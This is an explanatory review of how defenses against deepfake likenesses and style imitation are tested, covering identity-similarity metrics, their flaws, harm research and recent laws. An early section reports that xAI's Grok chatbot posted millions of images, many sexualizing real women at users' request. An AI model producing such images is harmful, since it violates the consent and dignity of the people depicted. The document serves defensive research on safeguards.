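# How well automated metrics capture real harm in tests of safeguards against generative misuse

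## How safeguards against generated likenesses are tested

Image generators can show a real person in a scene that never took place, using only a handful of photos of that person. A safeguard, or defense, is any measure meant to stop a generative model from producing a harmful likeness of a person or an imitation of an artist. The company that runs the generator can apply some safeguards, such as a filter that refuses requests to undress someone. The photo's owner can apply others, usually a protective perturbation, which is a small, barely noticeable change made to a photo or artwork before publication and meant to make generative models process it badly. To test a perturbation, researchers feed protected photos to a generator and compute automated scores on the output.

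### The misuse that tests simulate

In face swapping, a generator takes the face of the person in a source photo and puts it into a target picture, which supplies the pose, expression and lighting. The victim is normally the person in the source photo. *ID-Eraser* (2026), which proposes a defense against face swapping, criticizes earlier work for protecting the target picture instead.

Personalization means fine-tuning an image generator (training it a little further) on a few photos so that it can depict a particular person or style in whatever setting a prompt describes. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models fine-tuned to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Most of the makers had used low-rank adaptation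 (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model frozen. LoRA needs as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Some newer tools skip fine-tuning and instead use a separate network, often a face recognizer, to extract the person's identity from the photo. *DLADiff* (2025) argues that a defender has to expect both methods.

In editing, the attacker alters one existing photo with a text instruction or by having the model repaint a marked region. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Over nine days around New Year 2026, it posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X, many in response to users who asked it to undress women in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images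 of women.

Grok is a closed commercial system, and few editing defenses have been tested against one. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, rates the evidence on editing defenses as largely confined to the laboratory. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that none of the existing methods it tested worked against closed commercial editors. A good score against an open model that researchers can run themselves is therefore weak evidence that a defense would work against the tools that produced the flood of images on X.

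Style imitation is personalization with an artist's works in place of a person's selfies, and defenses against it are tested in almost the same way. In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) ran eight defenses through one pipeline, on 50 people and then on 50 artists. The difference is that a viewer has to recognize a style of painting instead of a face, so a face recognizer can't be used to score the results.

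A defense that works in one of these settings may do nothing in another. *Copying As Defense* (2026) makes this point about "protecting an image", arguing that what a defense should disrupt depends on what the attacker wants to preserve, modify or generate.

### The defender's problem

Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, write the defender's goal as a single optimization problem. Where the safeguard simply adds a perturbation δ to the photo, the problem is:

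maximize over δ: L( G(x), G(x + δ) ), subject to d( x, x + δ ) ≤ ε

- x is the original photo, and x + δ is the protected one.
- G is the generator. G(x) is the clean output, the image it makes from the unprotected photo, and G(x + δ) is the protected output.
- L is a measure of discrepancy, a number that grows as the two outputs come to differ.
- d measures how far the protected photo departs from the original.
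- ε is the budget, the largest departure the defender will accept.

The measure d is very often the largest change to any single pixel value. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, limit d to 12/255, so each value can change by at most 12 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The formula gives a higher score when the outputs differ more, and L alone determines which differences count. Suppose the protected output shows the same woman, just as recognizable, in front of a ruined background. An L based on pixels would give the defender a good score even though the likeness survived. Detecting that failure requires an L that compares faces.

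Personalization makes the problem harder because G is no longer fixed. The attacker builds the generator by fine-tuning on the protected photos, so every change to δ also changes the model that δ is supposed to disrupt. In *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023), whose test became a template for later ones, Le, Phung and colleagues describe this as a two-level problem. The attacker picks the model weights that best reproduce the protected photos, and the defender picks the perturbations that make the resulting model as bad as possible at depicting the person. They concede that "it is hard to define a unified evaluation function" for how badly the model does this, and they count a defense as successful if the generated images have awful quality, show no recognizable human subject, or show the wrong person.

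The defenders could not optimize that goal directly, so they optimized a simpler one. The generators are diffusion models, which learn by predicting the noise added to an image and then make new images by removing noise step by step. The defender chooses a change to the image, δ, that makes the prediction error large. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the error and clips any change that exceeds the budget.

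### One test from start to finish

The main experiment in *Anti-DreamBooth* runs as follows.

1. Choose photos. Le and colleagues took 50 people from each of two public face collections, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2. Each person contributed 12 photos, cropped to 512 by 512 pixels: four to protect, four clean ones for the defender's own use, and four clean ones held back for a further experiment.
2. Perturb them. The strongest method, which the authors call ASPL, alternates between training a stand-in for the attacker's model and adjusting the perturbation against that stand-in. Fifty rounds took about five minutes on a data-center graphics processor.
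3. Fine-tune. Playing the attacker, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, on the four protected photos for 1,000 steps. They used DreamBooth, a personalization method that ties the person to a meaningless word, here "sks".
4. Generate. For each person they made 30 images from the training prompt, "a photo of sks person", and 30 from a prompt the model had not seen, "a dslr portrait of sks person".
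5. Score. A face detector looked for a face in each image, and the share of images without one is the Face Detection Failure Rate (FDFR). Where it found a face, a face recognizer compared it with the real person's photos, which gives Identity Score Matching (ISM). Two further scores rated image quality: SER-FQA, made for faces, and BRISQUE, made for pictures in general.
6. Average over all images and people, and compare with the same run on unprotected photos.

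On VGGFace2 with the training prompt, ASPL raised FDFR from 0.07 to 0.63 and cut ISM from 0.63 to 0.33. SER-FQA fell from 0.73 to 0.31, and BRISQUE, where higher is worse, rose from 15.6 to 36.4. Le and colleagues also ran a user study with 40 participants, but their comparisons between defenses, budgets and attack conditions are based on the four scores.

An average score does not show how much resemblance varies between images, which matters to an attacker. An average ISM of 0.33 could mean that every face faintly resembles the victim, or that a third of the faces score 0.8 and the rest 0.1. In the second case, the attacker can keep the high-scoring third and delete the others.

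The headline figures also come from the "convenient" setting, in which the defender knows the attacker's base model and prompt. Further tests changed one condition at a time. With two of the four training photos unprotected, ISM rose back to 0.53. Saving the protected photos as JPEG files at quality 50 before fine-tuning raised it to 0.56, not far below the 0.63 measured with no defense. The perturbation budget matters as much. ISM was 0.58 with a budget of 0.01 and 0.15 with a budget of 0.15, but the larger budget leaves plainly visible traces on the photo, so two defenses are comparable only at similar visibility.

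The procedure has changed little. In December 2024, Guo, Nie and colleagues described ISM, BRISQUE and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as "common metrics" in *Protecting your portraits*. In November 2026, Park and colleagues compared ten defenses on faces using FDFR, ISM, FID, BRISQUE and a combination of FDFR and ISM. The prompt was still "a photo of sks person", but they used 20 people instead of 50, 16 images per person instead of 30, and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

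These choices change the scores considerably. On CelebA-HQ, Le and colleagues (2023) measured an ISM of 0.68 without protection and 0.50 with ASPL. Park and colleagues (2026) reran ASPL in their own setup and got 0.454 and 0.325. ISM fell by a little over a quarter in both experiments. But the unprotected images in the 2026 experiment scored lower than the protected ones in the 2023 experiment, so an ISM value can be interpreted only within the experiment that produced it.

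### Embeddings and cosine similarity

ISM, like many of the other scores, relies on a face recognizer such as ArcFace, a network trained to tell whether two photos show the same person. The network turns each face into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training pushes the embeddings of one person's photos to point in nearly the same direction, so two faces can be compared by measuring the angle between their embeddings.

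Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and can be illustrated with embeddings of just two numbers. If the real face has the embedding (3, 4) and a generated face has (4, 3), the products of their matching entries add up to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, which are both 5, gives a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A second generated face at (4, −3) scores 0, because 12 − 12 = 0, so it has nothing in common with the real face by this measure. A third at (6, 8) scores exactly 1, because it points in the same direction as (3, 4) and length doesn't affect the score.

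### Four families of scores

The scores in use differ mainly in what they compare with what.

| Family | What it compares | Examples | Counted as stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A generated face with photos of the real person | ISM, face-match rates | Lower similarity |
| Distance between image sets | A whole batch of generated images with a batch of real ones | FID | Larger distance |
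| No-reference quality | Nothing; the score rates one image on its own | BRISQUE, CLIP-IQA, SER-FQA | Worse quality |
| Difference from the clean output | The protected output with the clean output | Mean squared error, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | Larger difference |

Researchers group these metrics differently. Baek and colleagues put FID with the scores that compare protected and clean outputs, and they treat FDFR as a measure of visual quality. Park and colleagues include FDFR in their identity score. FDFR is hard to classify because a missing face might mean that the person no longer appears in the picture or only that the picture is badly distorted.

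Scores in the last family best suit face swapping and editing, where the same inputs yield a clean and a protected output that line up pixel by pixel. The same formulas also serve as d in the defender's problem, which can be confusing. PSNR, which measures how closely two images match pixel for pixel, should be high between a photo and its protected copy and low between the two outputs. Ye and colleagues report it in both roles.

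Authors choose which families to include in a paper. Ye and colleagues aimed to test both identity and style protection, but none of the six output scores they report uses a face recognizer. Their ranking of defenses for faces therefore largely reflects how poor the generated pictures were.

### From a low score to less harm

All of these are proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for the outcome of interest, here harm to a person. A proxy's validity is how well it tracks that outcome. A score can be precise, matching to three decimals on every run, and still track something else. Validity also depends on what the score is used for. Cosine similarity between ArcFace embeddings may be excellent for matching two ordinary photographs, the job the network was trained for, but poor for predicting whether classmates would recognize a girl in a distorted generated picture. The direct way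 to check validity is a human-agreement study, which tests whether a score ranks images as human raters do.

Concluding from a table of scores that a safeguard prevents harm requires three inferences. The first is that if the scores indicate weak resemblance or poor quality, people will not recognize the person depicted. The second is that if they do not recognize the person, they will not believe the image. The third is that if they do not believe the image, it does no harm.

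The first step is already unreliable for quality scores. Park and colleagues observe that in the outputs of the older defenses they compared, noise and texture spoil the images, but the subject usually stays recognizable. Such an output meets the first of the three success conditions in *Anti-DreamBooth* and still exposes the person. Identity scores are closer to measuring the harm, but they cover only the face, and someone who knows the victim may recognize them by their hair, build or a familiar room.

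The second step can fail when an image has a caption, because viewers can identify a blurry face from a name posted under it. Without a caption, the step seems almost true by definition, since nobody can take an image for a picture of someone they do not recognize in it.

No score in the table measures the last step. The Grok images appeared on the chatbot's own public account, often in reply to a visible request, so anyone following the exchange could tell that software had made them. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who found an image of herself there and demanded its deletion. Her complaint, "I didn't give you my permission", would hold even if no viewer believed the picture was real.

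## What makes a generated likeness harmful

Checking a proxy for harm requires a clear account of the harm itself. A harmful likeness is a generated image that people take to depict a particular person and that wrongs or injures that person. Four properties matter here:

- Resemblance: the image looks like the person.
- Identification: viewers take the image to depict that person.
- Belief: viewers think the image records something that really happened.
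- Injury: the person depicted suffers for it. Injury covers losses such as distress or a lost job, and also wrongs, such as the sexual use of someone's image without consent.

Resemblance depends only on the image and the person's face. Identification and belief depend on who is looking and what accompanies the image, and injury depends on the person depicted. A program given a generated image and a few reference photos therefore has the information to estimate resemblance, but it lacks much of the information needed for the other three.

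### How the properties come apart

An image can resemble someone without viewers identifying them. If a man generates a near-perfect portrait of a nurse he knows and posts it without her name on a forum where nobody has met her, the people there won't know who she is.

Viewers can also identify a person without believing the image. University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit*, a teaching handout, describes someone who, as a joke, inserts two friends, Laura and Jamie, into an intimate scene from a romantic comedy. The video appears in a group chat that Laura and Jamie both read, with a clear label from a deepfake website. Everyone in the chat knows who the two people are and that the scene never took place.

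Likenesses that people believe are real but that injure no one are just as easy to find. In its guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) lists a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. Employees may well mistake the video for a recording, but it does not injure an executive who commissioned it.

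Laura and Jamie may also be humiliated by a video that nobody thinks is real, and some harms do not require an audience. In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, a briefing on criminal law reform, McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) argue that making a sexual deepfake matters even before anyone shares it, because the maker can share the file on purpose or by accident and a hacker can steal it. They reject a comparison with private fantasy for that reason. A threat to share the picture can also do damage before anyone else has seen it. Euronews (2026) cites research in which threats to post explicit media without consent raised the odds of suicide plans, suicide attempts and self-harm.

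Resemblance still matters in these cases because a threat to publish is more frightening when the victim expects others to recognize her, and a stolen file does more damage when it shows her face. A safeguard that destroys the likeness removes some of the danger, but how much depends on facts outside the image.

### What people judge to be harmful

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, ran the experiment that bears most directly on belief. They asked a representative sample of U.S. adults about deepfake videos made without the subject's consent, and varied whether the video was labeled as fictional. The label did not reduce how wrongful people thought pornographic videos were, but it substantially reduced the perceived wrongfulness of other videos. Changing the content of those other videos from inherently defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use, to something more innocent also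 reduced it substantially.

In a follow-up, participants judged making and spreading deepfake pornography to be as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. If the wrong lay mainly in deceiving viewers, participants should have judged the fake to be the milder offense whenever viewers knew it was fake.

These results suggest that what a safeguard must achieve depends on the kind of image. A faked video of a politician taking drugs does harm by convincing people, so a defense that leaves the output visibly artificial could help. The same defense may help much less against a sexual deepfake, because even an openly fake one counts as wrongful. However, Kugler and Pace's label marked the video as fake without making the person harder to recognize. A poor-quality output may do both, so their results may not fully apply to it.

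Consent seems to matter more to people than deception does. *Violation of my body* gave 315 U.S. participants short scenarios that varied who made the synthetic media, what they did with it and why. Lack of consent was the most common reason for finding a scenario unacceptable. Participants judged intimate partners who made such media more favorably than strangers, but only if the maker meant no harm. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents considered deepfake pornography harmful even though public awareness of it was still low, and 2.2% reported having been victims.

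Other experiments varied the victim's characteristics. In a preregistered study, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed digitally generated sexual images to 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, varying the victim's gender and race. Participants in all three countries thought women suffered more than men from both the making and the circulation of the image. Fido and colleagues (2022) gave 290 people in the United Kingdom one of four written scenarios, which varied whether the victim was a man or a woman and a celebrity or an ordinary person. Participants judged deepfakes of celebrities, especially male celebrities, less harmful and less criminal. PsyPost reports that participants who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy were also less likely to see harm and more likely to blame the victim.

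An image score cannot capture most of these differences, and it is not clear that it should. A score fitted to the harm ratings in these two experiments would be lower for deepfakes of men, which may reflect what people assume about men more than the harm those men experience. Bystanders' ratings are also a proxy for harm, and the psychopathy result shows that they depend partly on who does the rating.

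None of these experiments varied how closely the image resembled the victim or how realistic it looked, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Many gave participants only a written description of a deepfake, and participants probably imagined a convincing one. The results therefore show how harmful people consider a successful deepfake, but not how much harm remains after a defense has distorted the generated face.

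This is a serious gap, because nobody knows whether halving ISM also halves the harm. The harm might hardly change until the face is unrecognizable and then drop sharply. Researchers could settle part of this by producing the same scene at several levels of distortion and asking the depicted person, their acquaintances and strangers to judge each version.

Victims' accounts are consistent with the experiments on consent. Survivors whose accounts appear in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) call what happened to them sexual abuse, sexual violence and sexual harassment. The taxonomy treats these as harms that depend on distribution, and it adds a separate harm that arises when the image is made. The category of harm at creation draws on the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, who describe the exploitation of one person's sexual identity for another's gratification.

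Victims may also find that others doubt they were harmed. In *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, Le and Döring (2026) analyzed Reddit discussions started by victims, perpetrators and bystanders. Some replies offered support, while others played down the harm or marveled at the technology. Victims who report such images to platforms often find the process opaque, hostile and ineffective, according to research summarized in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026).

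These accounts come from people who chose to speak, so they can't show how common each kind of injury is. But some victims say the use of their likeness is itself the injury, regardless of what viewers believe.

### What the laws ask about

Lawmakers have had to decide which of the four properties to write into a definition, and three recent laws made different choices.

In 2025 the U.S. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent. The Act calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery". To qualify, the image must depict an identifiable individual, and a reasonable person who views it as a whole must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". A face, a likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, can make someone identifiable. For a forgery of an adult,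 prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it.

Under the authenticity test, a defendant might argue that a visible "AI-generated" label, or an absurd setting, makes the image as a whole distinguishable from a real photograph. The definition does not mention labels, so courts will have to decide. If they accept the argument, the Act will not cover some of the images whose labels made no difference to Kugler and Pace's respondents.

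Under the EU's AI Act, a deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition does not require the subject to be identifiable or human, so a misleading picture of a product can qualify. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the draft guidelines called for an appreciable resemblance, though not an identical one. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the maker does not have to intend any deception.

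The phrase "to a person" does not specify which person. The European Commission advises whoever publishes the content to consider the whole audience they can reasonably foresee, rather than an average viewer. That audience includes children, elderly people and others whom a fake may mislead more easily, and looking authentic to them may be enough for the content to count as a deep fake. The publisher does not have to consider people who see the content only because a third party passed it on. Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deep fake, but the context matters too. The definition triggers a duty to disclose that the content is artificial, but it does not prohibit the content.

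In July 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban began to apply on December 2. A recital, which guides interpretation of the law, ties realism to depicting the face, voice or body in a "credible real-life manner". The setting need not be realistic, and the depiction need not fully match the person's appearance, but the ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. The test does not require a viewer to believe the image is real, so labeling an image as AI-generated would not obviously take it out of the ban.

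| Law | Resemblance | Identifiability | Apparent authenticity | Whose judgment counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (U.S.) | No separate test | Required | Required | A reasonable person |
| Deep fake definition in the EU AI Act | Required | Not required | Required | The foreseeable audience, including people who are easier to mislead |
| EU ban on nudification systems | No full match required | Required | Not required, but the depiction must be lifelike | No viewer specified |

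None of the three sets a threshold that a face recognizer could check. The EU ban comes closest to regulating the testing of safeguards. If a company's system could foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images without significant technical modification, the company must have safeguards that reliably prevent this. The recital calls for measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. An obvious measure of this is how often the system still produces a prohibited image when people try to misuse it, which is different from the average similarity of the faces it generates.

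### Why acquaintances recognize what strangers cannot

Identification depends heavily on whether the viewer knows the person. Burton, Wilson, Cowan and Bruce (1999), in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, tested this with footage from an ordinary security camera. Viewers who knew the people in the footage identified them very well, but those who did not performed very poorly, as did police officers with experience in forensic identification.

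The researchers then edited the clips to hide the head, the body or the way the person walked. Hiding the body or the walk made recognition slightly worse for viewers who knew the people, and hiding the head made it far worse. These viewers had been relying on the face, even in footage too poor for strangers to use. Someone who knows the victim may therefore recognize them from a badly degraded face.

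The usual explanation is that a friend has seen the same face laughing, tired, badly lit and ten years younger, and has learned which differences to ignore. A stranger with one reference photo lacks that experience and compares the two pictures, including their lighting, angle and camera. In *Variability in Photos of the Same Face*, Jenkins, White, Van Montfort and Burton (2011) asked participants to sort 40 photos of two Dutch celebrities by person. British participants, who did not know the women, typically made seven or eight piles, while nearly all the Dutch participants correctly made two.

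If the raters in a test of a defense are strangers to the person depicted, they may compare a distorted output with a clean photo and answer "different person" when the victim's sister would recognize her at once. The defense then appears stronger than it is against the people whose recognition is likely to hurt most, such as family, classmates, colleagues or a former partner.

Strangers can also make the opposite error. They may accept a nearly right face that the depicted person's sister would immediately see is someone else. Because the error can favor or disfavor the defense, researchers can't correct for using strangers by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

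Security footage loses detail through blur and low resolution, whereas a disrupted generator may add texture, warp the features or draw a different face altogether. Burton and colleagues did not test distortions of that kind, and familiarity can help only where some of the person's own appearance survives. Raters may also know some of the test faces well and others not at all, because CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, the collections used in the *Anti-DreamBooth* experiment, consist largely of public figures. Unless researchers ask raters which faces they know, the results will mix judgments of familiar and unfamiliar faces.

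### A poor likeness with a name under it

Suppose a student fine-tunes a generator on a classmate's protected photos. The defense works as intended, so the output is a sexual image of a young woman who looks only vaguely like the classmate, and ISM is low. The student posts the image anyway, with the classmate's full name and school.

Viewers who have never met her can identify her only by the caption. They don't know what she looks like, so a mediocre likeness convinces them almost as well as an excellent one. A future employer who searches for her name may be in this position. Her friends can see that the face is wrong and may conclude that the image is fake. But they also know whom the student meant, and she has to go to school with people who have seen it.

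The three laws would apply differently to the image. The resemblance requirement in the AI Act's definition might exclude it. The EU ban may still cover the system that made it, because the depiction does not have to match her appearance fully. It is less certain, however, that a name in a caption can make the person in an image "identifiable". The American test is hard to apply because a reasonable person who has never seen her can judge whether the image looks like a photograph, but not whether it looks like her.

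The defense did provide some protection. Without a generator or any photos of the victim, the student could have put the same caption under a picture of an unrelated woman. Personalization adds the victim's own face to that older form of abuse, and the defense removed most of the resemblance. Few people will accept a name under a smear of colored noise or a picture of an elderly man. Still, the case shows that viewers can identify a victim from an image that bears little resemblance to her, and that a test on uncaptioned images will overstate the protection whenever attackers name their victims.

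### A real face on an invented body

When a nudification model repaints only the clothing in an ordinary photo, it leaves the original face in place, so identity similarity is high by construction. The score is 1 if the reference is the same photo and the tool copies the face exactly. Editors that regenerate the whole picture may alter the face slightly, but a user who wants the victim recognized will keep the versions where the face is still recognizable.

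A high ISM here shows only that the picture depicts the victim, which was already known. It doesn't measure the part that the model generated. If one defense makes the editor fill the marked region with gray static, the attack has failed, but the face is intact and ISM stays near its maximum, so the defense appears useless. Under another defense, the editor generates a convincing naked body, but the faint perturbation left on the face confuses the face recognizer without changing what people see. ISM falls, and the defense appears protective even though the attack succeeded.

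A metric based on how far the protected output differs from the clean one would catch the gray static, but it would also score a defense well for merely making the editor generate a different, equally convincing body. Testers also cannot rely on resemblance to the person's real body, because they have no reference photo of it and the EU ban does not require a complete match. They need to measure whether the edit exposed or sexualized the person, and whether the result looks like a credible human body.

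Someone still has to decide where harm begins. The EU ban covers a manipulation only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or changes the nature of a sexual act, and the recital excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. An edit that puts a woman in a bikini therefore seems to fall outside the ban, as does the edit in the title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, if the suit covers her intimate parts. A safeguard could block every image the ban covers and still let through many that the women in them would call a violation.

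## How identity-similarity scores are computed

Programs can estimate resemblance better than the other three properties of a harmful likeness, and most tests of personalization defenses estimate it with Identity Score Matching (ISM). Like *Anti-DreamBooth*, *Location Matters* (2026) pairs ISM with the Face Detection Failure Rate (FDFR), but it uses six prompts, one of which describes the person holding a knife.

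### From an image to a score

Computing ISM takes five steps.

1. Detect. A face detector such as RetinaFace searches the generated image and returns a confidence value for each face. Park and colleagues accept a face only at a confidence of 0.9, and they pad the image by 25% first.
2. Align. Software locates five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth). It then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that they land at fixed positions in a square of 112 by 112 pixels.
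3. Embed. A face recognizer, usually ArcFace, turns the square into an embedding of 512 numbers.
4. Compare. The tester takes the cosine similarity between this embedding and the average embedding of the real person's clean photos. Le and colleagues call the result a "cosine distance", but the values in their tables are similarities, so a higher number means a closer match.
5. Average the similarities over the images in which the detector found a face, and then over people.

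Alignment can change the result a great deal. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) studied a related kind of defense, which alters a photo so that face recognizers can't match the photo itself. They found that only one of 13 published methods detected and aligned faces in its evaluation. Most of the others shrank the whole photo to the recognizer's input size or cropped a rough box around the face. When the researchers rescored one standard method's files with proper alignment, average similarity to the person's clean photo rose by 0.109, and the method lost 56% of its measured protection.

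The loss occurred because the perturbation was tuned to one way of resizing the photo. Generated images don't have such a perturbation, so the loss may be smaller for them. Still, scores from two papers that prepare faces differently don't measure quite the same thing.

### What ArcFace learns

ArcFace learns by sorting photos into people. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained their largest models on millions of photos of more than 85,000 people. During training the network keeps one direction, or center, for each person, and it has to place every photo near the right center. The loss for one photo of person y is:

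loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

- θ_y is the angle between the photo's embedding and the center of the right person.
- θ_j is the angle to the center of another person j, and the sum runs over all the other people.
- m is the margin, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees.
- s is a scale factor, set to 64, which sharpens the differences.

The fraction in brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the right person, and the margin lowers it. Suppose a photo lies 40 degrees from the right center and 70 degrees from the only other center. Without the margin, the cosines are 0.77 and 0.34, the probability is practically 1, and the network has nothing left to learn from this photo. With the margin, the loss treats the photo as if it lay 69 degrees from the right center. The probability falls to about 0.80, so training keeps pulling the photo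 toward its own center and away from the other.

The embeddings therefore form a tight cluster for each person, well separated from the others. In one of Deng and colleagues' models, test photos were on average 28 degrees from the mean embedding of the person shown (a cosine of 0.88). The nearest other person's mean was on average 67 degrees away (a cosine of 0.40).

The loss formula has no term for how much two people look alike. A photo of the victim's sister counts as a photo of a different person, so the loss pushes it away if it lands near the victim's center. The push is strongest for the faces that land closest. Some resemblance probably survives in the embedding because similar faces are hard to separate, but training never rewards the network for placing the sister closer to the victim than a stranger.

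This matters because a defended generator often produces a face that belongs to nobody. The face may have the victim's jaw and someone else's eyes, or it may be badly distorted. ArcFace still gives it a score. A face that scores 0.35 may well look more like the victim than one that scores 0.25, but ArcFace's training does not guarantee this. Only a comparison with human raters can show whether it is true.

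Readers also can't tell from a low score what happened to the face. *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) tested defenses designed to replace the victim with another chosen person. With one defense, the generated faces had low similarity scores for both people because the defense had distorted the face without giving it a new identity.

### ISM, FDFR and their product

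Suppose the generator makes N images of one person, and the detector finds a face in n of them. Write e_i for the embedding of the face in image i, and r for the average embedding of the person's clean photos. Then:

FDFR = (N − n) / N

ISM = (1/n) × Σ cos(e_i, r), summed over the n images with a detected face

combined score = (1 − FDFR) × ISM

ISM excludes images without a detected face. A defense can therefore raise ISM, and look less effective, by destroying the faces that resembled the victim least. If it destroys every face, ISM is undefined.

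The combined score, which Guo and colleagues call adjusted ISM (aISM) and Park and colleagues call FSS, is meant to correct this. It multiplies ISM by 1 − FDFR. Since 1 − FDFR equals n/N, the n cancels, leaving the sum of the similarities divided by all N images. Each image without a detected face therefore counts as a similarity of zero, which is roughly what a recognizer gives two unrelated people. Park and colleagues compute the score for each person separately, count a person with no detected faces as zero, and then average over people.

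Guo and colleagues use the same name, ISM, but they average the generated embeddings before taking the cosine with the reference, whereas the usual ISM averages the individual cosines. If two generated faces have embeddings 60 degrees to either side of the reference, each has a similarity of 0.5, so the usual ISM is 0.5. The average of the two embeddings points straight at the reference, so their version gives 1. When all embeddings have length 1 and the average similarity is positive, averaging first never gives a lower score. ISM values from the two procedures should not go in the same table.

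### Two defenses and four scores

Suppose two defenses are each tested on 100 generated images. With defense A, the detector finds a face in only 10 images, each with a similarity of 0.60. With defense B, it finds a face in all 100, each with a similarity of 0.30.

| Score | Defense A | Defense B | Better defense by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDFR | 0.90 | 0 | A |
| ISM | 0.60 | 0.30 | B |
| (1 − FDFR) × ISM | 0.06 | 0.30 | A |
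| Images above a match threshold of 0.5 | 10 | 0 | B |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. FDFR and the product describe the whole batch, most of which is useless to the attacker under A. ISM describes only the detected faces. The count is the number of images a recognizer would match to the victim.

For an abuser who keeps only the best picture, the count of images that pass the threshold is the most relevant measure, because the 90 failures under A take him only a little time. If each image independently has a one in ten chance of passing, 30 images give him a 96% chance of at least one success. If a stronger defense lets through one image in 100, he needs only about 300 images for nearly the same chance. A tester therefore learns more about this attacker from the upper tail of the similarities (the few best images) than from the mean.

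One remedy would be to report each person's highest similarity score across a fixed number of images, but the highest of many scores can come from a recognizer error. At a threshold that wrongly matches 1% of strangers, 100 pictures of unrelated people have a 63% chance of producing at least one match. The tester would need to run the same number of unrelated faces through the recognizer and record their highest score for comparison.

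The count also depends on 0.5 being the right threshold. If the victim's friends would recognize her in images that score 0.30, defense B has left the attacker with 100 usable images, and defense A is much better.

### The same conflict in published results

AdvDM is an early defense that perturbs photos to raise a diffusion model's prediction error. SimAC is an add-on that, among other things, chooses which denoising steps to attack. Wang, Tan and colleagues compared AdvDM with and without the add-on in the supplement to *SimAC*. The last column below is the product of their published averages.

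| Prompt | ISM, AdvDM → with SimAC | FDFR, AdvDM → with SimAC | (1 − FDFR) × ISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" | 0.32 → 0.45 | 70.48% → 72.18% | 0.094 → 0.125 |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 0.25 → 0.27 | 65.37% → 80.48% | 0.087 → 0.053 |
| "a photo of sks person looking at the mirror" | 0.29 → 0.26 | 35.10% → 73.61% | 0.188 → 0.069 |
| "a photo of sks person in front of eiffel tower" | 0.09 → 0.08 | 38.10% → 48.10% | 0.056 → 0.042 |

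FDFR improved for every prompt, but for the first prompt ISM worsened, rising from 0.32 to 0.45, and the product worsened too. Losing a few low-scoring faces raises the mean similarity of the rest, but it can't raise the total unless the lost faces had negative similarities, and the total per image rose by about a third. So if the published ISM weights each face equally, the faces that were still detected resembled the victim more. The face-quality score in the same supplement also suggests this, having doubled from 0.20 to 0.41.

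For the portrait prompt, however, ISM rose slightly while the product fell, as one would expect if the add-on had mainly eliminated faces that were already poor likenesses.

Wang and colleagues suggest that AdvDM may suit the first prompt, which the attacker also used for fine-tuning. They give more weight to the other prompts because they expect real attackers to ask for new scenes. That is reasonable for judging the average attack, but an attacker who tries several prompts will keep the pictures from whichever one works.

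### Where to put the threshold

Engineers normally set a match threshold by comparing many pairs of photos of different people and choosing the similarity score that only a small share of the pairs, say 1%, exceed. That share is the false-accept rate. The threshold therefore depends on the recognizer, the collection of faces and how the faces are cropped.

Researchers often reuse thresholds from earlier papers instead of fitting their own. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of the 13 methods they studied relied on the same four constants, which first appeared in 2021, and that no paper in the chain explains where the values came from. The constants give a false-accept rate near the intended 1% on aligned faces, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole images, where they are too low. Thresholds that low count too many matches, which made defenses look weaker than they were.

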